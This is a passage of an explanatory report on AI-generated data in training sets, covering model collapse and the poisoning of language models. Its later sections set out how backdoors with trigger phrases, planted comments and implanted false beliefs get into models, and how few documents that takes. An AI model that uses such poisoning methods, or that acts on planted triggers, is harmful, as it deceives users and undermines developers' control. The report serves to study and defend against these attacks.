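**Decoy pages** are synthetic pages that a website generates for unwelcome crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, described its decoy system, AI Labyrinth, in a March 2025 blog post. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's instructions, it can lead the crawler into a maze of AI-generated pages instead of blocking it. The links to these pages also help Cloudflare identify crawlers, because human visitors do not see them and would not follow them several pages deep. Cloudflare said it based the pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Unlike the deliberate poisoning discussed in a later section, AI Labyrinth is meant to waste the crawler's time.

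Decoy pages could still enter a training set, and many quality filters favour fluent text about science. The risk falls mainly on developers whose crawlers ignore sites' instructions. The Olmo team's crawler for academic PDFs identified itself and obeyed sites' rules, so it was less likely to collect such pages. It is unknown how much decoy text has reached any training set.

Paid contributors can submit chatbot output as their own work. AI companies pay people to write example answers, rate responses and label images, often at a fixed price per item, which gives contributors a reason to take shortcuts. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site a text to summarise. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. This was one small experiment on a task that chatbots do well, so the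 figure may not apply to other work.

Contamination here is harder to notice than on the web, because the data arrives labelled as human-made. Some tasks also leave almost nothing to examine. For *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA used 13,500 human judgements of generated videos, in which people answered yes, no or unclear to questions about things like anatomy and motion. Nothing suggests that those contributors cheated, but if someone had passed such questions to a chatbot, a text detector could not have identified the source of a one-word answer. The buyer would have to watch how people worked or include questions that chatbots are known to get wrong.

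Public repositories pose a different problem because they often separate data from its explanation. The student's earthquake file has columns for station, time and ground acceleration. If its description omits the drill, a researcher collecting seismic data may accept it because the columns and units match those of real files. The file also bypasses the web-text filters. Citizen-science projects, in which volunteers contribute observations, have a similar weakness. Other volunteers may agree that a photograph shows a kingfisher, but their agreement does not establish that anyone saw one at the stated place.

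A false page can also reach an AI system's answer without any training. When a user asks a question, many chatbots search the web and add text from some of the results to the question, and the language model then writes an answer from the combined text. If someone asks about earthquakes in the county and the search returns the blogger's copy, the chatbot may report the drill as a real event that same day.

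The drill page would be one of 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo training mixture, but it might be one of only five pages a model retrieves, so a single false page matters far more in retrieval. But the retrieval error can stop as soon as the blogger corrects the page or the search engine drops it, whereas a trained model keeps what it has learned. Retrieval can also preserve evidence of origin that training discards. If the chatbot links to its source, the user can open the blog and look for other reports of the earthquake.

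### Scoring a collection before training

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for measuring contamination in a whole collection before anyone trains on it. The score requires a sample of text from before generative AI became common, but no examples of synthetic text and no access to the model that wrote it.

The score combines three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Synthetic text should have less variety, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement. If *f* is the list of three measurements for a collection, *μ* their average in the older text and *Σ* a matrix describing how they vary together, the score is

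s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance. If the three measurements were unrelated and lay 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from normal, the score would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The matrix prevents two measurements that usually move together from counting twice.

Myakala and colleagues have tested this only on a very small scale. In one experiment, they mixed eight clean sentences with six repetitive templates to make 36 collections of 20 documents each. The score ranked the collections well by their share of template text, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect ranking). Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97. They note that their templates were easy for that measure to detect and did not resemble fluent AI writing.

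They also tried text from four small language models. When they excluded scoring models related to the one that wrote the text, a generated document scored higher than a clean one 82% to 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each test used only 12 clean and 12 generated documents, and results varied considerably between runs.

The team set the threshold on a separate sample, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and got between 4.4% and 6.7% across six kinds of text. An earlier method had wrongly flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic collections. But the team had generated the supposedly human text from templates in every category except computer code, so these figures do not show how the score would perform on real contracts or medical notes.

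The practical benefit is also unproven. The researchers trained a small model on a collection that was 70% synthetic, then removed the highest-scoring parts to see whether the model learned facts better. The synthetic text had not impaired its learning, so there was no loss to reverse. When they removed three quarters of the collection, they began to delete the facts themselves. They have not yet compared the score with existing detectors such as Binoculars, or tested it on text from several generations of models trained on each other's output.

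The amount of computation could be an obstacle too. The full method took between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens on a single processor core. At that rate, the 4.5 trillion web tokens in the Olmo mixture would need roughly 17 to 32 million core-hours. Myakala and colleagues call their measurement an upper bound because they used no graphics processors and handled one document at a time. Using the three language models only for borderline cases reduced the computation by about 62%.

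Even a reliable score of this kind would miss the drill page. An official wrote its prose, so the wording would look human, and one page would hardly change the average for a large collection. The earthquake is simulated, but the score does not compare a page's readings with those from real seismic stations.

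## What does unlabelled AI output do to the models trained on it?

AI output does the most damage when it replaces human data. If each new model learns only from text that the previous model wrote, rare subjects disappear first, and after enough rounds the output turns into nonsense. If developers keep the old human data and continue to add more, the damage is usually small or slow, although rare cases remain at risk.

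Researchers call this deterioration *model collapse*. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

### Where the errors come from

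Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error, which build up from one model to the next. The main one is sampling error. Suppose one web page in a million mentions a certain disease. A model that imitated the web perfectly would still have a 37% chance of writing a million pages without mentioning it. A second model trained only on those pages could not learn that the disease exists, and neither could any model after it.

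Limited capacity causes a different error, which more data cannot fix. If a program can only draw a single bell curve and the data has two separate peaks, the curve will be highest somewhere between them, where there may be hardly any data. On its own, this error happens only once, because the next program can copy a single bell curve exactly.

The remaining error comes from the training procedure, which may not reach the best fit even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

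### The language-model experiment

To test this on text, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with about 125 million adjustable values. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the collection and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on this artificial collection, used that model to generate another, and repeated the process.

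The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m's perplexity fell from 115 to 34 after training on the original text. Later models, trained on generated text, still learned part of the task but had higher perplexity than this first model. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

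Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant account of church architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more that it would never have produced. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases were the cause, but when they penalised repetition, perplexity doubled.

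The models in this test generated text by searching for the most probable continuations, which favours common phrasing and probably sped up the loss of variety. But each generation of models wrote its text in response to real Wikipedia passages, which probably slowed the drift. Shumailov and colleagues expected larger models trained from scratch to collapse too, but did not run that experiment because of its carbon emissions.

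### The simplest case

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to 100 readings of a town's daily high temperature. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the observed readings most probable. It then draws 100 new readings from the curve, discards the old ones, fits another curve to the new readings, and repeats.

For a bell curve, the maximum-likelihood centre is the average of the sample, and the variance is the average squared distance from that centre. This variance is slightly too small on average, because the centre of a sample lies closer to the sampled points than the true centre does. With *n* readings and a true variance of σ², the expected estimate is (1 − 1/*n*)σ². Each round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after *k* rounds it is

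(1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ σ².

With 100 readings and 100 rounds, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original variance. If the temperatures originally had a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 °C. A day above 30 °C, which used to occur about once in two years, occurs about once in 8,000 years if the new curve is still centred on 15 °C.

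The centre will usually have moved, though. Each sample's average differs from the centre of the curve that produced it, and nothing corrects that error in the next curve. After *k* rounds the expected squared error in the centre is (1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ)σ², which equals the variance the curve has lost. In this example it is 63% of the original variance, so the centre is typically off by about 4 °C.

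Most runs retain less variance than the 37% average, which is raised by a few runs that keep a wide spread. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance remains.

Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for a slightly different estimate of the variance, which divides by *n* − 1 and is correct on average. The variance still tends to zero with probability 1, because random rises and falls of the same percentage do not cancel out. A fall of 50%, for example, needs a rise of 100% to undo it. The average variance stays constant because a few increasingly rare runs have an enormous spread. The centre also wanders without limit, so the expected distance from the original data grows for ever.

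Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues describe a general process in which the training data can mix new output, data from the previous round and original data, but their theorems assume that only new output remains. Their *Author Correction* (2025) fixed a misprint in the formula for this assumption. Most of the later dispute is about the assumption itself.

### What changes when old data stays

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of replacing old data and of keeping it. The web is closer to the second case because old pages largely remain available and developers can combine many crawls, as the Olmo team did.

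A simple example is a model that estimates an average from a set of real measurements, with an error of *e*₁. It then generates an equally large set around its estimate, with the same scatter as the real measurements. The average of the new set has an error of *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₂ is new sampling error.

If the second model is trained only on the new set, its error is *e*₁ + *e*₂. The third model's error is then *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃, and so on. These sampling errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error of the *k*th model is *k* times that of the first.

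If the second model sees both sets, it averages them, and its error is only *e*₁ + *e*₂/2. The third set makes up a third of the data, so the third model's error is *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/3. Squaring turns these fractions into 1/4 and 1/9, and the expected squared error after *k* models is the first model's multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*k*².

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that keeping old data limits the error in linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from *d* inputs. Suppose each round of training generates *T* examples with noise of variance σ². If new data replaces old, the squared error after *k* rounds is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) multiplied by *k*. If old data stays, the multiplier is instead 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*k*², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

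They also considered an intermediate case, in which developers discard all the old data but generate a larger synthetic set each time. The error then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., slowly but without limit.

| Models trained | Old data replaced | Old data replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
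| No end | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

*Expected squared error for the average, as a multiple of the first model's.*

In the last column, the error stays bounded but never falls below 1, so every later model is worse than the first. The synthetic measurements contain no information about the world that the first model lacked.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained four small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, starting from scratch in each round. Error on held-out text rose when each round's output replaced the earlier text, but stayed level or fell when they kept all the earlier text and added the output to it. Enlarging the synthetic set without keeping the original text slowed the damage but did not stop it, as the theory predicts. The original text was a synthetic collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether models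 preserve the data they start from, whatever its origin.

A model of molecular shapes gave similar results over eight rounds, but a model of celebrity faces did less well. With replacement, its faces all came to look alike. With accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the faces lost minor details such as glasses and accessories but kept major differences such as gender. This looks like the early stage of collapse, even though all the real photographs were still in the training set.

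In theory, keeping old data also doesn't guarantee that models will avoid collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied maximum likelihood with accumulating data. Under standard assumptions, collapse can be avoided even as the real share falls towards zero, provided that the sample size increases, even slowly, with the number of rounds. But they constructed artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast, even though maximum likelihood would have worked on purely real data.

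### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 publications. Three concern the model's error on real data, and require it to rise at all, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose variety, lose rare cases, blur separate categories together or include things that could never occur in the real data. Under the eighth, a model has collapsed if additional data improves it less than it would have without synthetic content.

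The result of an early version of the OPT-125m experiment, from 2023, meets only some of these definitions. Perplexity first rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

| Definition of collapse | Did the experiment show it? |
|---|---|
| Any rise in error | Yes |
| Error that grows without limit | No |
| Loss of rare cases | No, according to Schaeffer and colleagues |
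| Blurring of separate categories | No, according to Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Output that the original model would never produce | Yes |

Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion about rare cases is debatable, because the later models did produce more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability. Their argument about the bell-curve theorem is stronger. The error in that theorem grows without limit because the curve's centre drifts, though readers tend to attribute the growth to the vanishing tails.

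In an experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this increase collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same chart as evidence against collapse because the measure had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away all their old data. Meta's training sets, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first generation of Llama models to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so he is partly defending his own result. The position paper still treats the loss of rare cases as a serious threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) is more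 pessimistic and describes collapse as a well-founded phenomenon with significant implications for making generative models larger.

### Is one real data point enough?

A result published in Physical Review Letters in May 2026 found that adding a single outside data point to any amount of synthetic data can prevent collapse. But the main derivation, in the preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the toss of a biased coin.

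Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model estimates this share from 100 tosses, generates 100 tosses from its estimate, estimates the share again from those, and so on. The expected share in the next round always equals the current one, so nothing pulls the estimate back towards 70%, and it drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%. It then stays there, because a model trained only on heads never generates tails. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the probability of ending with all heads equals the starting share, here 70%.

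If each round includes one real toss, a model that has come to generate only heads can recover. A real tail will eventually appear in the data, and the model will start to generate tails again, even when the synthetic tosses vastly outnumber the real one.

The real toss has to be a new one in every round, which news reports easily obscure. Even then, a model can escape permanent collapse and still be badly wrong most of the time. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for the long-run distribution of the model's estimates. For the 70% coin with one real toss per round, it implies that the model's share of heads is typically off by about 26 percentage points, however many synthetic tosses there are. With ten real tosses per round, the typical error is about 10 points.

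King's College London, Roudi's university, says in its press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one outside data point is enough "in all cases". In the preprint, however, the outcome depends on the model and the source of the outside data. The preprint also shows that a prior, a built-in preference for some values over others, can replace the outside data in some models but fails in one of its examples. According to King's College London, the researchers found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hope to test larger networks next. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that language models have far more adjustable values than classical statistics assumes. Marsili calls the process they studied simple and stylised in a news item from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where he works.

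### How much fresh real data does a model need?

On the actual web, people keep publishing new material, so real and synthetic data arrive together. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) analysed this case in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* In their setup, developers add new real data and new output from the latest model to their existing data each round, then train on all of it.

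Let *r* be the real share of what they add, and suppose that with clean data alone the error would shrink in proportion to *t*⁻ᵖ after *t* rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that with contamination, the error shrinks at least as fast as

*t* to the power −min(*p*, *r*),

apart from a logarithmic factor when *p* and *r* are equal. The models therefore keep approaching the true distribution as long as some real data arrives in every round.

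They may approach it very slowly, however. For many simple estimates *p* is 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Contamination does not change this if more than half of the new data is real. If only a quarter is real, guaranteeing half the error takes 16 times as many rounds, and if a tenth is real, it takes about 1,000 times as many.

Amin, Bie and colleagues at Google Research independently found the same threshold in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026). They calculated the exact variance when a learner estimates an average by weighting all past data equally. The estimate's error shrinks at the normal rate while real data makes up more than half of each round, and more slowly below that. Because the calculation is exact, the slowdown in this case is real and not an artifact of the proof.

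This threshold can't reliably be compared with the AI share of newly published pages, which various studies put at roughly 35% to 50%, because nobody knows the value of *p* for a large language model. The theorem by Wang and colleagues also does not directly cover the usual method of training one, which minimises cross-entropy (a measure of how improbable the model considered the actual next token). Wang and colleagues also assume that a model's raw output goes straight back into the data, whereas on the web people select, edit and publish it first.

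Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 125 million parameters, training it further on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its perplexity got steadily worse. When 10% of the text was real, the model kept much of its variety and its perplexity kept improving. Shumailov and colleagues had seen minor degradation with the same percentage, but they drew the real text from the original data each time, whereas Wang and colleagues supplied passages the model had not yet seen. New real data seems to help more than repeating the old, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

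The theorem also assumes that the real data is accurate. If the data has a constant bias, the models converge on the biased distribution. For example, more readings from a heated thermometer would only narrow a model's estimate around the wrong temperature.

### When nobody can tell which items are synthetic

All these methods let real and synthetic items mix, but most developers would rather separate them. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, list data cleaning, watermarking and synthetic-data policies among the usual responses, along with "blissful ignorance". Their theoretical analysis gives some support to cleaning, watermarking and output filtering but identifies conditions under which these can fail.

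Amin and colleagues studied a learner that sorts items into two classes. In each round it receives new examples, some with true labels and the rest labelled by the previous model, with no indication of which are which. The standard approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is to choose the rule that agrees with as many of the labels as possible.

This approach can fail on rare items. For example, a program might learn to label mushrooms as edible or poisonous from a first sample of 1,000 specimens. A species that makes up one in 1,000 of all specimens has a 37% chance of being missing from that sample. If it is missing, the program has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, all its later labels for that species are wrong too. If the program produces 60% of new labels and the rest are true labels, wrong labels for the species accumulate faster than right ones on average.

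The program corrects itself only if the right labels catch up. Amin and colleagues describe the running difference between wrong and right labels as a biased random walk. If the machine's share of labels, *a*, is more than half, the chance that the wrong labels take the lead immediately and never lose it is 2*a* − 1, or 20% in this example. If *a* is half or less, the right labels always catch up eventually.

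The problem would barely affect overall accuracy, because the species accounts for only one in a thousand specimens. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss an error that might seriously harm someone who eats the mushroom.

Amin and colleagues prove that two methods other than ERM learn the correct rule for any machine share below 100%. The faster one uses the learner's knowledge of the previous model. If a new label contradicts what that model would have predicted, the label must be true. The learner can focus on these contradictions to find where the previous model was wrong.

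This would be hard to apply to web text because a developer would need to know which model wrote the synthetic pages, and many companies' models write them. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that little research has examined the long-term effects of models learning from one another. Such mixing could help, because one model's output may contain information that another has lost, but it could also do harm if the models share gaps.

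### Synthetic text made for training

Synthetic text that developers add on purpose often improves their models. This is consistent with the collapse experiments above, in which each model trained on its predecessor's unchecked output. Developers who make training text, by contrast, usually start from human documents, choose the form of the output, and keep what works.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI company Hugging Face, systematically tested how AI-rewritten text affects the models trained on it. They had language models rewrite web pages in various forms. For each form, they trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, reasoning, mathematics and tables.

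| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Best ordinary web collection (DCLM) | 13.77 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| The original pages, without rewriting | 11.82 |
| Rewritten as textbook-style extracts | 11.81 |
| Cosmopedia, an existing synthetic collection | 10.33 |

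Rewriting pages as mathematics problems improved the score by 3.5 points over the unrewritten pages, while rewriting them as textbook-style extracts brought no improvement. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters produced training text about as useful as one with 27 billion, so the benefit seems to come less from the model's knowledge than from how it reorganises the page.

Some of the gain may reflect practice with the kinds of question in the benchmarks, which include mathematics problems and tables. Niklaus and colleagues also rewrote the pages only once and did not train a long series of models on each other's rewritings. Average benchmark scores are also a poor measure of whether rare subjects have dropped out. The results show that one round of well-chosen synthetic text can help, but not that many rounds are safe.

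Checking the output can also add new information. If a model writes a thousand computer programs and a developer keeps only those that pass tests, the programs kept reflect the test results as well as the model's tendencies. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that checking can reduce collapse if it is effective enough. Checking is less useful for invented observations, because a developer can check them only against independent measurements.

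### Has a deployed model collapsed?

The May 2026 Live Science article *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that model collapse has not happened in any AI system in actual use. It suggests that bland or increasingly inaccurate answers could be signs of a mild form. These are weak evidence, because a model trained entirely on human text can also produce bland prose and invent facts.

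The lack of a known case is better evidence against late-stage collapse than against early-stage collapse. Users would notice if a chatbot answered questions about churches with lists of jackrabbits, and its developer could go back to an older model or older data. Users would be much less likely to notice that the chatbot had lost information about a rare disease or a minor dialect. Wang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which language models trained repeatedly on a mixture of real and generated text stayed coherent while their output became less diverse.

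A developer could test whether this is happening by training two otherwise identical models, one on a recent crawl and the other on the same crawl with as much AI text as possible replaced by human writing of the same kind and date. The comparison would need questions about rare subjects, since an average score could hide the loss. The separation would be imperfect because detectors make errors.

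## Can someone plant false observations in training data on purpose?

Yes, in experiments researchers have given language models false facts and hidden behaviours by adding a few hundred to a few thousand documents to their training data. The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Chatbots have repeated claims from a network of Russian propaganda sites and described an invented eye disease as real, but the false pages may have reached them through live web search instead of training. These cases all involve text, and a later section covers altered weather observations.

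Data poisoning can work with far less material than the accumulation described so far, because planted documents all push the model the same way on one point. The mistakes in a crawl's AI-written pages are spread over countless subjects and push it in different directions. Whoever plants the documents can also pick a point on which little else has been written. In the Olmo 3 mixture, 250 documents would be about one web document in 12.6 million, but if they all contain a phrase that appears nowhere else, the model can learn about that phrase only from them.

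### Data that changes after someone has checked it

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, identified two points at which an outsider could alter a data set after its curator had examined it. One arises with image collections that consist only of web addresses and captions, because each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever registers them next can replace the pictures the curator saw with others that the developer will train on. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, estimates that altering 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60.

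The other weakness concerns sites that anyone can edit. Public archives copy Wikipedia at intervals, so even a false edit that volunteers soon remove will stay in the archive if the copy is made before they remove it.

Both weaknesses have simple remedies. A curator can publish a hash of every file alongside its address so that developers can reject files that have changed, although they will also lose pictures that a site has merely resized. An archive can hold back recent edits until volunteers have had time to check them. A collection that contains the files themselves, like the one the Olmo team published, avoids the expired-domain problem. Later research has mostly studied how little planted material can affect a model and whether such material can get in through ordinary web pages.

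### Why 250 documents were enough

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of typical length. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

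The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data. The documents taught a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a certain phrase. The model produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. A model that produces gibberish is useless at that moment but not dangerous.

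With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. Perplexity rose by more than 200 when the phrase appeared, and a rise of 50 means visibly degraded text. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so more than 20 times as much clean text gave the largest model no extra protection. This is probably because the clean text never contained the phrase, so the model never learned a different response to it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples.

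Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German. They saw it again in the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, where they planted examples that made the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

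The team did not test false beliefs, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to them. A false claim about a city's rainfall has to compete with every accurate page on the subject, so the number of documents needed may well grow with the size of the data. It is also unclear whether these backdoors would survive in a finished chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the researchers did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training.

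### Would planted text get past the filters?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined an obvious way to plant text in training data, which is to post it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. To test this without posting on real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies of crawled pages with their own text and ran the pages through the Olmo 3 filters.

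Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the rule-based, language and quality filters. Multiplying these three percentages gives a 0.13% chance that a random crawled page could carry a planted comment into the training set.

That share is small, but the total is very large. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. The filters rejected most of the pages, but the planted text had little to do with it, since pages with their natural comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The real share could be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored page.

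Graf and colleagues also tested what happens when developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims, because a fluent false statement looks like information worth keeping.

The team trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They then checked how often each model rated a statement favouring that company as more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did this at a rate close to chance.

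| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before instruction tuning | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before | 0.1% planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

*Rise in preference for the favoured company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.*

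Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, removed most of the effect in the largest model. Each company pair had only 20 test questions, so the remaining two or three points may be noise. Even the lowest dose for that model was about 520,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. On this evidence, a planted opinion is much easier to remove than the gibberish result might suggest, though commercial models are far larger than any in the table.

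Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare crawls of a page to find text added between them. Site owners can require logins and limit how fast anyone can post. Deleting every comment would be simpler but would also discard genuine observations.

### How firmly does a model hold an invented fact?

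Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied whether a model that repeats an invented fact also acts on it. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model on the result. They define the model's "belief" in a claim by whether the model applies it elsewhere, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

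By these measures, the training often succeeded. Models used the claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and most kept to them through four rounds of argument with another language model. Giving a second model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason did not help it recover the truth. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity could not distinguish the most plausible invented claims from real facts.

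Training instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text.

Most claims took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Whether the documents cited respected institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference, so a false page may not need a reputable-looking source to have an effect. But these numbers come from favourable conditions. Half the documents concerned a single claim, and they came at the end of the model's training. In a web crawl, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, and much more training would follow.

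Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, also trained existing models further on plausible misinformation. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, over 55% of answers changed from true to false. An outsider could hardly reach such ratios on a well-covered subject, though it would be easier on an obscure one, which has less competing text.

### From false answers to false accounts

A model may give a false answer without using it consistently. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered country. When they compared the true and false capitals directly, the models favoured the false one in 95.8% to 100% of tests.

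The researchers then used the models in a guessing game with eight cities. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the city that best fitted the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the same number of true statements. The rule can correct one wrong answer, which hides some of the effect. But even on a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model's answer favoured the false capital only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models.

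Slocum and colleagues' models applied their false facts much more readily than Tian and Rizoiu's did, which may be because of the training text. Tian and Rizoiu used short, direct statements, while Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of document. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety improved a model's use of a claim in indirect tasks but hardly affected its answers to direct questions.

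The game also revealed errors that a direct question would miss. Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, picked the right capital 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. Picks of the planted false city rose by only 10.3 points, so most of the extra errors were other cities. A general benchmark would not reveal the damage either. In a separate test with another model, false training lowered the score on a broad knowledge exam by only 0.3 points more than truthful training did.

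Tian and Rizoiu also used a false report that had actually circulated. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a model on a small dataset in which 100 passages, or 1.76%, came from such posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

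The claim that police had arrested arsonists appeared as fact in 15 of the model's 36 answers. The result varied widely between training runs, from two of 12 answers to eight. After training on corrected versions of the posts, the claim appeared in three answers, and after training on neutral text, in one. The answers often repeated the story of the arrests without the number 183, so a fact-checker who searched for the number would miss many of the false accounts. In the researchers' experiments, later training on the truth restored the correct fact but did not correct the decisions that depended on it.

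Auditors may have other ways to find an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the claim, partly because the generated documents used words for surprise unusually often. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of the training in how a model's internal activity had changed. The traces weakened when there were fewer planted documents or they were mixed with unrelated text, as they would be on the web.

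### Does labelling a text as false prevent the learning?

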